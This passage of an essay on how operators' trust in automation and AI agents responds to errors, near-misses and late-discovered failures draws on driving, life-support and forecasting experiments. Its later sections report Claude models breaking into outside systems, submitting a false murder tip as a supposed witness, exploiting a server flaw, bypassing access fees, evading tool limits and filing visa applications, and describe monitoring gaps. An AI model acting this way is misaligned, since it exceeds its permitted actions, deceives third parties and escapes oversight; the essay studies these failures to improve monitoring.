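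These results do not show that the crashes made no difference. Mishler had predicted that trust would fall more after the failure, and the observed difference was in that direction. A follow-up test could not establish that the two groups' trust was equal. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly higher trust after the failure to trust about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Mishler also asked participants to rate the system over all their drives so far, which would reduce the effect of any one event. The crashes were simulated, so nobody was hurt, and drivers who had been told to stay alert may have blamed themselves for them.

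Only one of the two groups had a warning, so crashes were not the only difference between them. A warning might preserve trust by showing that the car can detect its limits, or reduce trust by drawing attention to them. Comparing the 26 people who crashed with the 16 in the same group who swerved in time would remove that difference. But it would have the same weakness as the picture task, since the people who swerved in time were probably warier to begin with.

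The cause of a failure seems to matter little when its consequences are the same. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, tested 56 drivers at the University of Tsukuba. For half, the automation switched off because of fog, a limitation its designers had foreseen, and for the rest it malfunctioned on a bend. Both groups got a warning and took over successfully. Average trust fell by 3.6 points out of 100 in each group, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Trust more than recovered on the next, error-free drive. Trust scores also did not differ clearly between conditions in *Under pressure*, an experiment with silent and explicit failures in a simulated automated car.

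The average in the Tsukuba experiment combines drivers whose trust changed in opposite directions. After the takeover, trust fell in 36 drivers and rose in the other 20. Some of this difference is random variation in the ratings, and some may arise because trust gradually grows with use. Some drivers may also have found it reassuring to get through the incident safely.

There appears to be no published experiment in which operators see the same error and chance alone decides whether it ends in a crash or a near-miss. The closest work is *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a set of studies whose participants read stories in which a self-driving car or a human driver bent traffic rules, for example by crossing a white line to avoid a pedestrian. The consequences ranged from a near-miss to a collision, and people's general acceptance of self-driving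 cars could improve or worsen depending on how the stories ended. The studies mainly examined whether people judge self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers, and reading about a stranger's car is very different from supervising one's own.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. In the picture task, a visible coin toss could decide whether a participant who had followed wrong advice lost money. Everything before the toss would be the same for both groups, so any difference in trust afterwards would be due to the harm. Some participants would also avoid a loss by luck, which did not happen in the original task.

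### Counting errors and counting harm

Suppose an AI agent carries out 1,000 database tasks and makes 20 errors. Reviewers and backups keep 19 of them from doing lasting harm, but the other permanently destroys data. An operator who remembers only the harmful error will put the agent's error rate at 0.1%, rather than the 2% they would get by counting every error.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things:

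harm rate = error rate × share of errors that do harm = 2% × 5% = 0.1%

The 0.1% is the rate of harm for the agent and its safeguards together. An operator who takes it for the error rate of the agent alone may decide that the reviews are a waste of time. If half of the errors then get through instead of one in twenty, the same agent will do harm in 1% of its tasks, ten times as often as before.

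Harmful errors are also too rare to show reliably whether the agent is changing. If they average one per 1,000 tasks, there is a 37% chance that a given thousand will contain none, and the operator who counts only harm will see a perfect record. If the agent's error rate doubles to 4%, there is still a 14% chance of a thousand tasks without harm. The operator who counts every error will easily notice the change, because the count will rise from about 20 to about 40.

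Nobody in these experiments ignored harmless errors altogether. If operators discounted them only as much as in the picture task, each of the 19 harmless errors would count as 0.74 of a harmful one. The total would be about 15 errors, an apparent error rate of 1.5%. That is below the actual rate of 2%, but much closer to it than to the 0.1% operators would perceive if they counted only the harmful error.

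Even that may exaggerate the problem, because the picture task has no neutral comparison. The gap between 3.7 and 5.0 points could mean that people are too lenient about harmless errors, or that they judge harmless errors fairly and overreact to harmful ones. If the second explanation is right, the 19 harmless errors would count in full and the harmful one would count as 1.35 errors. The operator would then estimate an error rate of 2.04% over the thousand tasks, close to the true 2%, and the only bias would be a brief excess of distrust after the harmful error. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to include errors whose outcome participants never learn.

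The calculation also assumes that the operator hears about all 20 errors. Participants in the picture task did, because they got feedback after every trial. At work, a reviewer may fix a wrong command without telling anyone, so the operator who approves the next command won't know about the harmless error and can't discount it.

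## Why do near-misses often reassure people?

In the experiments on automation, people trusted a system less after an error, even one that did no harm. But when Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin studied space missions, hurricanes and oil drilling, they found that people who knew of an earlier lucky escape tended to feel safer than people who didn't, and to take bigger risks.

Both findings can be true, because they concern different judgements. Participants in the picture task rated the aid, whereas those in most near-miss studies said what they would do about a danger, such as whether they would leave home before a storm. An operator whose agent wrongly deletes a database might trust the agent less but also worry less about wrong deletions if the data was recovered.

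### A project manager with good luck

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure, depending on the version they read. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and clearly lower after the failure.

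A manager who escaped failure by luck deserves much the same rating as one who made the same decisions and failed. Participants instead treated the near-miss like a clean success, even though a near-miss exposes the weakness almost as plainly as a failure does, while a clean success may not reveal it at all. This resembles the outcome bias in trust ratings from the picture task, but it looks much stronger.

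The difference may come from what people counted as the result. Participants in the picture task saw a result after every trial, but a space mission has one overall result, and the near-miss mission succeeded. People who supervise AI agents could be in either position. An operator who reads every command recognizes each error, but one who only checks whether the agent finished the job may count a near-miss as another success.

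Dillon and Tinsley describe the lenient ratings as a missed chance for both the manager and the organisation to learn. Nobody asks the manager to explain a mission that worked. In a later article, Tinsley writes that organisations sometimes ignore near-misses because of dysfunctional leadership, but that more basic psychological factors also play a part. The ratings fit that view, since NASA staff, who had experience of real projects, were as lenient as students.

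Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies tested whether near-misses also change people's own decisions. Participants entered each day's operations on a computer and could look up information such as estimates of wheel damage. The students played for payoffs. In one experiment, everyone read the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. People with near-miss information perceived less risk and chose the riskier option more often.

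The two groups' texts differed by a single paragraph, so the result is hard to attribute to anything else in the task. But people who read about a near-miss also learn that things turned out well. To separate the effect of the near-miss from that of the good outcome, researchers could give a third group a paragraph about an earlier mission that went smoothly. If that group took even more risks than the near-miss group, the near-miss would have served as a partial warning. If both groups took the same risks, people would be ignoring the near-miss and remembering only the good outcome.

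### Flood insurance, evacuations and oil drilling

People also seem to protect themselves less against natural hazards after a near-miss. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports that people with information about a near-miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. Some participants came from the general public, and others had a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. According to a press release on Newswise, the second group were experts, and some people chose no insurance at all after a near-miss.

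The result for the experts is more troubling, because they presumably knew that a lucky escape from one flood does nothing to prevent the next. If a house has a 2% chance each year of flood damage costing $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, and it is still $2,000 after a flood stops at the garden wall because the wind changed.

In the second study, Dillon and colleagues asked people whether they would evacuate before a hurricane, and varied the stated probability of damage. They still found a strong effect of near-miss information. If people had been using the near-miss to estimate unknown odds, giving them the odds should have removed most of the effect.

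Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended the research to three kinds of decision: household evacuation again, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. The participants differed in how much real expertise they had with such hazards. In every setting and group, people who saw a near-miss as a disaster that hadn't occurred underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier choices.

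Oil drilling is the closest of the three to supervising automation. A household can only get out of a hurricane's way, but a drilling company can stop work, inspect its equipment or add another barrier. An operator who becomes too relaxed about a technical system therefore gives up some chance to prevent an accident, as well as some protection from it.

### How an escape makes a danger feel smaller

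Dillon and Tinsley distinguish statistical risk, which a person can calculate from figures, from perceived or felt risk. They argue that near-misses reassure people by lowering the felt risk, while the calculated risk stays mostly unchanged.

The process might run like this for someone supervising the database agent. The operator has learned that one in ten wrong deletions that get past review destroys data permanently. Then a wrong deletion gets past review, but an engineer restores the data from a spare copy within minutes. Asked for the odds, the operator would still say one in ten. But the operator now thinks of that quick recovery when considering wrong deletions, and the danger feels smaller. The next time forty commands are waiting, the operator skims them. If the operator used to stop nine wrong deletions in ten and now stops eight, twice as many get through, and the company loses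 data twice as often, although the odds of permanent loss from each one that gets through are unchanged.

Dillon and Tinsley speculate that felt risk and statistical risk differ because they come from two kinds of thinking. Felt risk would come from associative processing, in which an event brings to mind whatever has accompanied it before, and statistical risk from rule-based processing, the deliberate use of figures and rules. They also considered other explanations, including that people were simply revising the odds in light of new evidence. They concluded that people reduced their perception of the risk, though "not necessarily" the probability they would give for a failure.

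It is less clear how near-misses make a risk feel smaller. Dillon has since argued that a near-miss, through its effect on memory, changes how bad people expect the event to be but not how likely they think it is. Yet in the press release on the 2011 paper, Dillon suggested that people may acknowledge the role of chance and still come to see the good outcome as "more of a sure thing", which sounds more like a change in likelihood. Perhaps people don't separate severity from likelihood when they decide how worried to be.

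The final link, from feeling safer to taking risks, is also harder to establish than the others. An experimenter can randomly assign people to read about a near-miss, but can't randomly assign how worried they feel. A participant might make the riskier choice first and then report less worry to match it.

If this explanation is right, repeating the statistics to complacent operators won't help much, because they already accept them. The press release suggests that people may need explicit teaching to counteract their gut feelings, and that the story that comes with the figures matters.

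### A disaster that didn't happen, or one that almost did

People can draw opposite lessons from the same near-miss. Dillon calls a near-miss "resilient" when people see it as a disaster that did not occur, so the system seems able to withstand the danger. It is "vulnerable" when they see it as a disaster that almost happened, which shows them how exposed the system was.

Tinsley and colleagues found that the "vulnerable" reading of a near-miss, as a disaster that almost happened, counters the usual reassuring effect and encourages people to protect themselves. Wording can encourage this reading. People associate a hazard with something frightening when they are told about the harm an event nearly caused, and with something reassuring when they are told only that it did no damage.

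An accurate report on the database agent could either reassure readers or worry them. In one version, the agent deleted the customer orders on Tuesday, the team restored them within ten minutes, and no customer noticed. In another, the agent deleted the orders, the company had no backup of its own, and the orders survived only because an engineer had copied them the night before for an unrelated test. The first version describes a team that copes well, while readers of the second are more likely to ask what would happen on a night when nobody makes a copy.

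The vulnerable wording may only cancel the reassurance. Dillon compared people who received the two kinds of near-miss information, and those given the vulnerable wording could act more cautiously than the others without being any more cautious than people who had heard of no near-miss at all. A manager who circulates an account of a lucky escape may therefore not make staff more careful, even with the vulnerable wording.

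Some people tend to interpret near-misses one way, however they are worded. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, published in 2017, introduced the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, a questionnaire that measures this tendency. Its developers gave 21 trial items to 298 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept ten of the items. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a person's answer to each item to the strength of the underlying trait, which helps to identify items that distinguish well between people. A polytomous item has more than two possible answers.

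The developers compared the scores with measures of risk taking and locus of control (how far people believe they control what happens to them) to establish that the scale measures something distinct from both. The scores also predicted how people responded to a written near-miss. This is evidence that how people interpret a near-miss depends on the person as well as the event, but it doesn't show that the scale would predict what an operator does at work months later.

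Such individual tendencies might help explain why the same safe takeover in the Tsukuba driving experiment lowered some drivers' trust and raised others'. Those drivers did not complete the scale, so this is only a guess.

Dillon asks which interpretation a group would adopt if some members had experienced resilient near-misses and others vulnerable ones, but leaves the question to future research. The question matters wherever several people share the job of approving an agent's commands. The colleague who restored the data may remember the incident as a success, while the one who approved the deletion may remember being frightened by it.

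### When is it reasonable to feel reassured?

Tinsley and colleagues call people's lower estimate of danger after a near-miss illegitimate, which seems right for the lucky escapes they studied. But a caught error is evidence that a safeguard works.

Suppose a company has put new safeguards around its database agent. The operator thinks they are equally likely to be strong, stopping 99% of the agent's errors, or weak, stopping 50%. Then the agent makes an error and a safeguard stops it. Strong safeguards are about twice as likely as weak ones to stop an error, so the operator now has reason to think the safeguards are about twice as likely to be strong as weak.

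When an error gets past the safeguards and only chance prevents harm, the near-miss is evidence that the safeguards are weak. If weak safeguards let through 50 errors in 100 and strong ones let through one, such an error is 50 times as likely when the safeguards are weak.

| What the operator has seen | Odds, strong to weak | Chance that the next error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 25.5% |
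| One caught error | 2 to 1 | 17.4% |
| Six caught errors in a row | 60 to 1 | 1.8% |
| One lucky escape | 1 to 50 | 49% |

The data survives in every case, so an operator who looks only at the outcome will treat a caught error and a lucky escape alike, even though it would take six caught errors in a row to outweigh one lucky escape.

Even a caught error is partly bad news, because it shows that the agent makes errors. The overall risk is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that get past the safeguards. One caught error reduces the operator's estimate of that share by about a third, from 25.5% to 17.4%. If it also raises their estimate of the error rate by more than about 46%, the estimated overall risk goes up.

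That can easily happen with an agent that has a clean record. An operator who estimated an error rate of one in a thousand from about a thousand commands should roughly double that estimate after the first error. The estimated chance that a command is wrong and gets past the safeguard then rises by more than a third, even though the safeguard caught this error. An operator who had already counted 20 errors in a thousand commands would raise the estimated error rate by only about 5%, and the estimated chance of an error getting through would fall by more than a quarter. So the same caught error should worry an operator who thought the agent almost never went wrong, but reassure one who expected errors and wanted to know whether the new safeguards could stop them.

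This assumes that the operator hears about every error. If errors that get through leave no sign, an operator who sees ten caught errors in a month can't tell whether the agent made ten errors and strong safeguards stopped them all, or made twenty and weak safeguards missed half.

The figure of 1.8% also assumes that all errors are equally hard to stop. A reviewer who has caught six misspelled database names may still miss a deletion that looks plausible, and the figure would then be far too optimistic. It is also not always clear whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm. In one example from the press release, a bomb happens not to go off quickly enough, which gives people nearby time to intervene. They stop the attack, but they might not have time to do so again.

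A lucky escape can reassure an operator who doesn't know how often such events end badly. Suppose the operator thinks that errors which get past the safeguards destroy data either 10% or 50% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. The chance of an escape is 90% at the lower rate and 50% at the higher one, so one escape makes the lower rate 1.8 times as likely as the higher. The estimated chance of harm from the next such error drops from 30% to 24%. The operator can legitimately worry slightly less about each error that gets through, but the escape has also shown that the safeguards probably let many through.

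Differences in what people already know about the risk could explain some of the disagreement between safety specialists and everyone else. If a specialist knows from accident records that one such error in ten causes serious harm, another near-miss doesn't change that figure, but a colleague who doesn't know it can take each near-miss as slight evidence that the errors are fairly harmless. This does little to justify the reassurance felt by participants in the evacuation study, who were given the probability of damage, unless they had some reason to doubt it.

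### Experience outside the laboratory

Most of these findings come from studies in which people read about a near-miss and then made a hypothetical choice. Reading about a storm that turned away at the last moment is quite different from living through one. A real near-miss might frighten people into taking more care, or it might leave them with a stronger memory of having been fine.

Studies of real experience don't settle whether near-misses make people complacent. Dillon describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for the first, Bertha, but it struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter expected that some of them might ignore the next warning. They found no such effect, and the needless evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions about the second hurricane, Fran. If near-misses reliably made people complacent,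 the effect should have appeared among these residents.

The evidence on farm accidents is mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which farmers were more averse to risk after a near-miss, and some in which they saw less chance of a severe injury and felt more in control. Three studies are cited for both findings, so the results may differ within studies as well as between them. Any extra caution may also wear off with time.

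Residents who had been through the Loma Prieta earthquake in California behaved more as Dillon and Tinsley would predict. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* reports that people who came through the first shock without much damage tended to assume that later threats would be limited too. The researchers who studied them called this normalization bias. It is related to the normalisation of deviance, by which organisations come to accept repeated anomalies. Some of the residents' confidence may have been justified, though, because a house that stands through an earthquake has passed a test, unlike one that a hurricane happened to miss.

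Few of the studies involve automation. One exception, *Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control*, compared how NASA's operators ran the Mars Science Laboratory rover before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. The paper identified four aspects of their work that are sensitive to changes in perceived risk, including how far the rover travelled and how often the operators used its autonomous driving. The wheels were damaged, so the incident was not a near-miss, but the same records could show whether operators rely more on automation after one.

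An experiment with an AI agent could test whether trust and perceived risk change independently after a near-miss. After the agent made an error that by luck caused no harm, participants would rate how much they trusted it and how dangerous its errors seemed. The researchers would also record how many of the agent's next commands participants read before approving them. If participants came to trust the agent less but also saw its errors as less dangerous, a questionnaire about trust alone would make them look more careful than they were.

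## What happens to trust when an error is found late?

A silent error looks like a success until someone discovers it, so operators' trust rises when it ought to fall. Researchers have fairly good evidence about how operators check systems before an error is found, but very little about what happens to their trust afterwards.

### How unnoticed errors raise trust

Suppose the database agent issues 1,600 commands a month and gets 10% of them wrong. In the first month, the operator reads every command and finds all 160 errors. To save time, the operator then starts reading only a share of the commands, set at five times the apparent error rate, or half. Errors in the unread half go unnoticed, so in the second month the operator finds only 80, decides that the agent has improved, and reads even fewer commands.

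| Month | Commands read | Errors found | Errors unnoticed | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 160 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 800 | 80 | 80 | 5% |
| 3 | 400 | 40 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 200 | 20 | 140 | 1.25% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in the fourth month as in the first. The operator mistakenly divides the errors found by all 1,600 commands, which counts every unread command as a success. Dividing by the number of commands read would give 10% every month. This estimate is accurate only if the operator picks commands at random and notices the errors in them.

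Real operators don't follow a formula like this, but Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) describe a similar process in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper on the life-support experiment. Each piece of good advice raises trust, and the operator puts less effort into checking the next one. If nothing bad follows, the saved effort acts as a reward, and the operator checks even less. Failures lower trust and lead the operator to check more. A silent error instead raises trust and reduces checking, because the operator can't tell it from good advice.

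Operators may also forget weaknesses they never see. The review *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) describes a study in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months. Their cars had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and they had read about it in the owner's manual beforehand. Trust climbed steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations that drivers never encountered dropped out of their understanding of the system. The review adds that doing something else during a drive prevents people from observing how the car behaves. Similarly, someone who answers email while an AI agent works can't observe what the agent does.

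### Complacency and automation bias

Complacent operators miss errors because they check too little. Automation bias, a term from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which an operator follows wrong advice.

In three earlier studies with the simulated life-support system, between 20% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones. They had checked less than the participants who caught the error. But up to half of those who accepted it had looked at every reading they needed to recognize the error.

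Reichenbach and colleagues investigated why some students followed an aid's wrong diagnosis. As soon as students had accepted or rejected the diagnosis at the end of the session, the program stopped and they had to report what the aid had proposed and what the readings had shown. Of the 88 students, 11 had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 had trouble recalling what they had checked.

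The numbers are tiny, but they show why a record of checking can mislead. A log of mouse clicks would count those five students as having checked everything. Similarly, an operator who opens every command before approving it may have stopped taking in what the commands do. Dividing the errors found by the number of commands opened will then also give too low an error rate.

Exposure to failures seems to make people check more, as the early failure did in this experiment. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that operators who experienced failures of the aid during training were less complacent when they used it later. A warning alone seems less effective. The experimenters in 2010 told all their students that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses, but some still accepted the wrong one.

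The same experiment gives little support to the idea that people check steadily less as successes accumulate. Among students who had seen no early failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The difference is small enough to be chance, and students who worked through all four blocks did not clearly check less as they went on. Perhaps two hours is too short for habits to slip. Having seen the aid fail mattered more in this experiment than the number of successes, and operators whose system errs silently have probably never seen it fail.

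### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The receiver gave a few short beeps and showed "DR" in small type. The autopilot kept steering by the position it received, and nobody on the bridge noticed the change.

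The ship ran aground near Nantucket about 34 hours after the antenna failed, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's timeline. (Lee and See put the time off course at 24 hours.) When it grounded, the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt.

The officers still plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the same GPS receiver that was misleading the autopilot. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, so each new plot looked like a sensible continuation of the last. In the Beta model with equal weights, an officer who begins with a trust of 0.80 and counts 33 such plots as successes ends with a trust of 0.95. The officer should have given these plots no weight, because they would have agreed with the autopilot wherever the ship was.

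The ship carried an independent second receiver, which used the Loran-C network of land-based radio stations. Comparing its position with the GPS position would have exposed the error. The officers also had other clues on the last evening. The chief officer expected a buoy, saw something on the radar in roughly the right place, and took it for the buoy. The second officer did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. By then, high trust in the GPS was affecting how they interpreted everything else.

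An agent's own log can be as poor a check as those hourly plots. If the agent has mistaken the live database for test data, its log will show a routine clean-up, and an operator who reads the log every day will become more confident without learning whether the agent is working on the right database. Checking that a few recent customer orders are still in the live database would be a better test.

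### Misses and false alarms

A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger and staying silent. If that silence protected trust, misses would hurt trust less than false alarms do, but the evidence is mixed. Some earlier research found that false alarms hurt trust more, and suggested that people notice and remember them better. Two driving experiments suggest that misses do more damage.

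In *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust*, Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) had 80 people do a visual search task while a simulated car drove itself and scanned for stopped vehicles. Each drive contained twelve events. Depending on the group, the system made no errors, four false alarms, four misses, or two of each. Trust at the end of a drive was lower after misses than after false alarms (*p* < .001).

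However, drivers found out about these misses. Those who failed to take over in time lost points when the emergency brakes came on, and after every event the screen showed a question about whether the driver's trust had changed. The experiment shows that a miss lowers trust more than a false alarm does when the driver knows about both. That makes sense, since a miss can lead to a crash, while a false alarm is mostly a nuisance.

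Outside the laboratory, the comparison depends on how many misses operators discover. If they learn of only one miss in ten, a discovered miss would have to reduce trust ten times as much as a false alarm for the two types of error to damage trust equally overall. A developer who monitors operators' trust ratings could then conclude that false alarms are the bigger problem, although the misses are more dangerous.

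The other experiment is weaker evidence. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 30 people in a simulated car that approached a crossing in fog and suggested braking or driving on. Participants had seven seconds to decide. The suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Average trust was 3.57 out of 5 in what the researchers call false-alarm events and 3.46 in miss events.

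Those labels are misleading because they describe the error that could have happened at a crossing. In a miss event there was a pedestrian whom the system might overlook, and in a false-alarm event there was none. The averages include all the trials in which the system was right, and even the group whose system never made an error. In that group the gap was 0.09 points, almost as large as the overall gap of 0.11, so most of the difference may come from the presence of a pedestrian. Li and colleagues report the difference as significant, but the value they print for the test (*F* = 2.844) is too small for that. It may be a misprint, because it is identical to the value they give for another comparison.

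Participants in the experiment may have paid less attention the more reliable the system was. They rated their awareness of the situation at 3.26 out of 5 when the system was right half the time, 3.05 when it was right three times in four, and 2.74 when it was always right. One person in the last group said she had practically stopped watching the road by the end. A system whose errors all go unnoticed may reduce attention in the same way, because it looks to its operator like one that is always right.

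### When the operator finds out

No published experiment appears to have had operators accept a system's output, keep working for days or weeks, and then learn that it was wrong. Most trust experiments reveal errors within seconds or minutes. Even in the life-support task, a student who accepted the early wrong diagnosis would have found out soon afterwards, because the alarm stayed red after a failed repair. Claims about how late discovery affects trust therefore rest mostly on theory and a few real cases.

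In the Beta model, finding errors late changes how trust develops but not where it should end up. For example, an operator starts with a trust of 0.80 (α = 8, β = 2) and approves 90 commands, nine of them wrong, giving successes and failures equal weight. If the operator learns of each error at once, trust ends at 89/100, or 0.89. If all nine errors stay hidden until the end, trust climbs to 98/100, or 0.98, then drops to 0.89 when the operator discovers them. The final evidence is the same in both cases, but an operator who learns of the errors late gets an unpleasant surprise instead of seeing the agent gradually prove itself.

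The second operator may not correct their trust properly, though. If they hear about all nine errors in a single meeting, they might treat the news as one failure, and their trust would fall only to 98/101, or 0.97. Or they may overreact and wonder whether any of the other 81 commands were right. That isn't unreasonable, since there may be other errors that haven't been found.

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found errors late several times. A misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet during security tests, and they had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found three incidents, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of tests. In August the company found those transcripts,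 which included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anyone who had adjusted their trust in July on the basis of three incidents had to adjust it again in September.

A late discovery is also evidence about the quality of the monitoring. Suppose good monitoring finds 90% of errors within a week, and poor monitoring finds 10%. An error is then nine times as likely to stay hidden for more than a week under poor monitoring as under good. Finding the same error within a week would have been equally strong evidence that the monitoring was good. The error is the same evidence about the agent in both cases. So an operator who learns of an old error has good reason to lose some trust in the agent and a lot more in the monitoring.

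The Royal Majesty's investigators divided the blame similarly. The loose cable set off the accident, but they attributed it mainly to the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them properly, and the poor design of the bridge system and its procedures.

Monitoring can also fail silently. The Next Web article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both a safety filter for outside contractors and the logging, so no record of the unfiltered conversations reached any review. Reviewers who saw no alarms in that period could easily have concluded that all was well.

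Discovering an error late may change operators' behaviour less than one would expect if they did the monitoring themselves, because reliance depends on self-confidence as well as trust. An operator who learns that they approved nine wrong commands may lose some of both. If both fall by the same amount, the operator may keep relying on the agent as before.

Researchers could adapt the picture task to test some of this. Half the participants would learn after every trial whether the aid had been right, and the rest only after every twenty trials. The aid would make the same errors for both groups. If another person had the job of checking the aid's advice, participants could rate their trust in the aid and in the checker separately.

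### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It filled in the tip form as though it were a witness who remembered someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had instructed it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

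Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it. They looked through the site's records and found that the tip had gone to spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic made the incident public on 9 October. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes four kinds of behaviour: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

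The police were less forgiving. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By the dates they gave, the tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to report it. The police also objected to the tip itself, saying that their own safeguards did not make it less serious for an AI system to pass off invented information as a witness's. They had lost trust in both the model and the company that was supposed to be monitoring it.

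Nobody seems to have measured how the disclosure affected the trust of people who use Claude. Anthropic did change its own reliance on the model, turning off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until the company could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. That condition concerns the monitoring at least as much as the model.

The tip was a silent error, since nothing alerted Anthropic when the model submitted it. It was also a near-miss, because a false lead could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. ABC News notes that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. The site may have recognised an automated submission, which would mean a safeguard worked, or it may have filtered the tip for some unrelated reason, in which case a slightly different one might have reached a detective. Either way, the police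 could not learn from it at the time, because they didn't know that an AI model had sent them a false tip or that their site had stopped one.

Claude models also submitted 20 applications for US visas during testing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), they submitted one in May and 19 in August, and the State Department had processed none when reviewers discovered them. EconoTimes attributes the applications and the tip to two different models, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) attributes both to a single model.

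These were also silent errors and near-misses, but it is harder to say what prevented the harm. Consular officers normally interview applicants before issuing a visa, so there was probably still a real safeguard ahead, but the applications had not reached it. If they were just waiting in a queue, Anthropic had time to find them only by luck.

The May application went unnoticed for at least two months before the model submitted the others. If Anthropic had found it by the end of July, it could have changed the test and probably prevented all 19.

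## What does a public failure do to trust, and can an explanation restore it?

Most people who read about the false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police had never supervised that model. People who learn of a public failure from the news may know nothing else about the system, whereas an operator can weigh the error against everything else they have watched it do.

The Beta model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose two people start with a trust in robotaxis of 0.80, based on little evidence (α = 4, β = 1, with equal weights for successes and failures). One takes 95 uneventful trips, which raise her trust to 0.99, and a failure then lowers it only to 0.98. The other has never ridden in a robotaxi. Reading about the same failure lowers his trust to 0.67, and reading about ten failures lowers it to 0.27, even if the company completed a million safe trips in the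 meantime, because safe trips don't make the news. Operators who miss silent errors have the opposite problem, because they count failures as successes.

Most of the public is closer to the second person. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Most were sceptical of the taxis' safety, and only 5% had recently used such a service, so the survey mainly reflects the views of people who had not recently ridden in one.

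### Betting against the better forecaster

People can abandon a system after seeing it err, even if they have also seen it succeed. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants, asking them to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. Some saw the results of 15 practice forecasts by the model, some saw their own, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

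The model was better in every experiment. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they made predictions about business students, and nearly twice as large in two experiments that involved ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters, 83% had seen the model do better, but the group was still among the least likely to choose it. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

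The effect was much weaker when the model's advantage was larger. Among people who had watched the model win, the correlation between having seen it and rejecting it (calculated from the reported test statistics) was 0.29 in the first experiment, but 0.09 (not statistically significant, *p* = .11) and 0.11 in the two airline experiments. These figures suggest that a clear enough advantage could overcome the aversion, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

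In the larger airline experiment, participants' estimates were too mixed to show that seeing errors made people misjudge the model.

| Estimate | People who saw neither forecaster | People who saw both | Actual figure |
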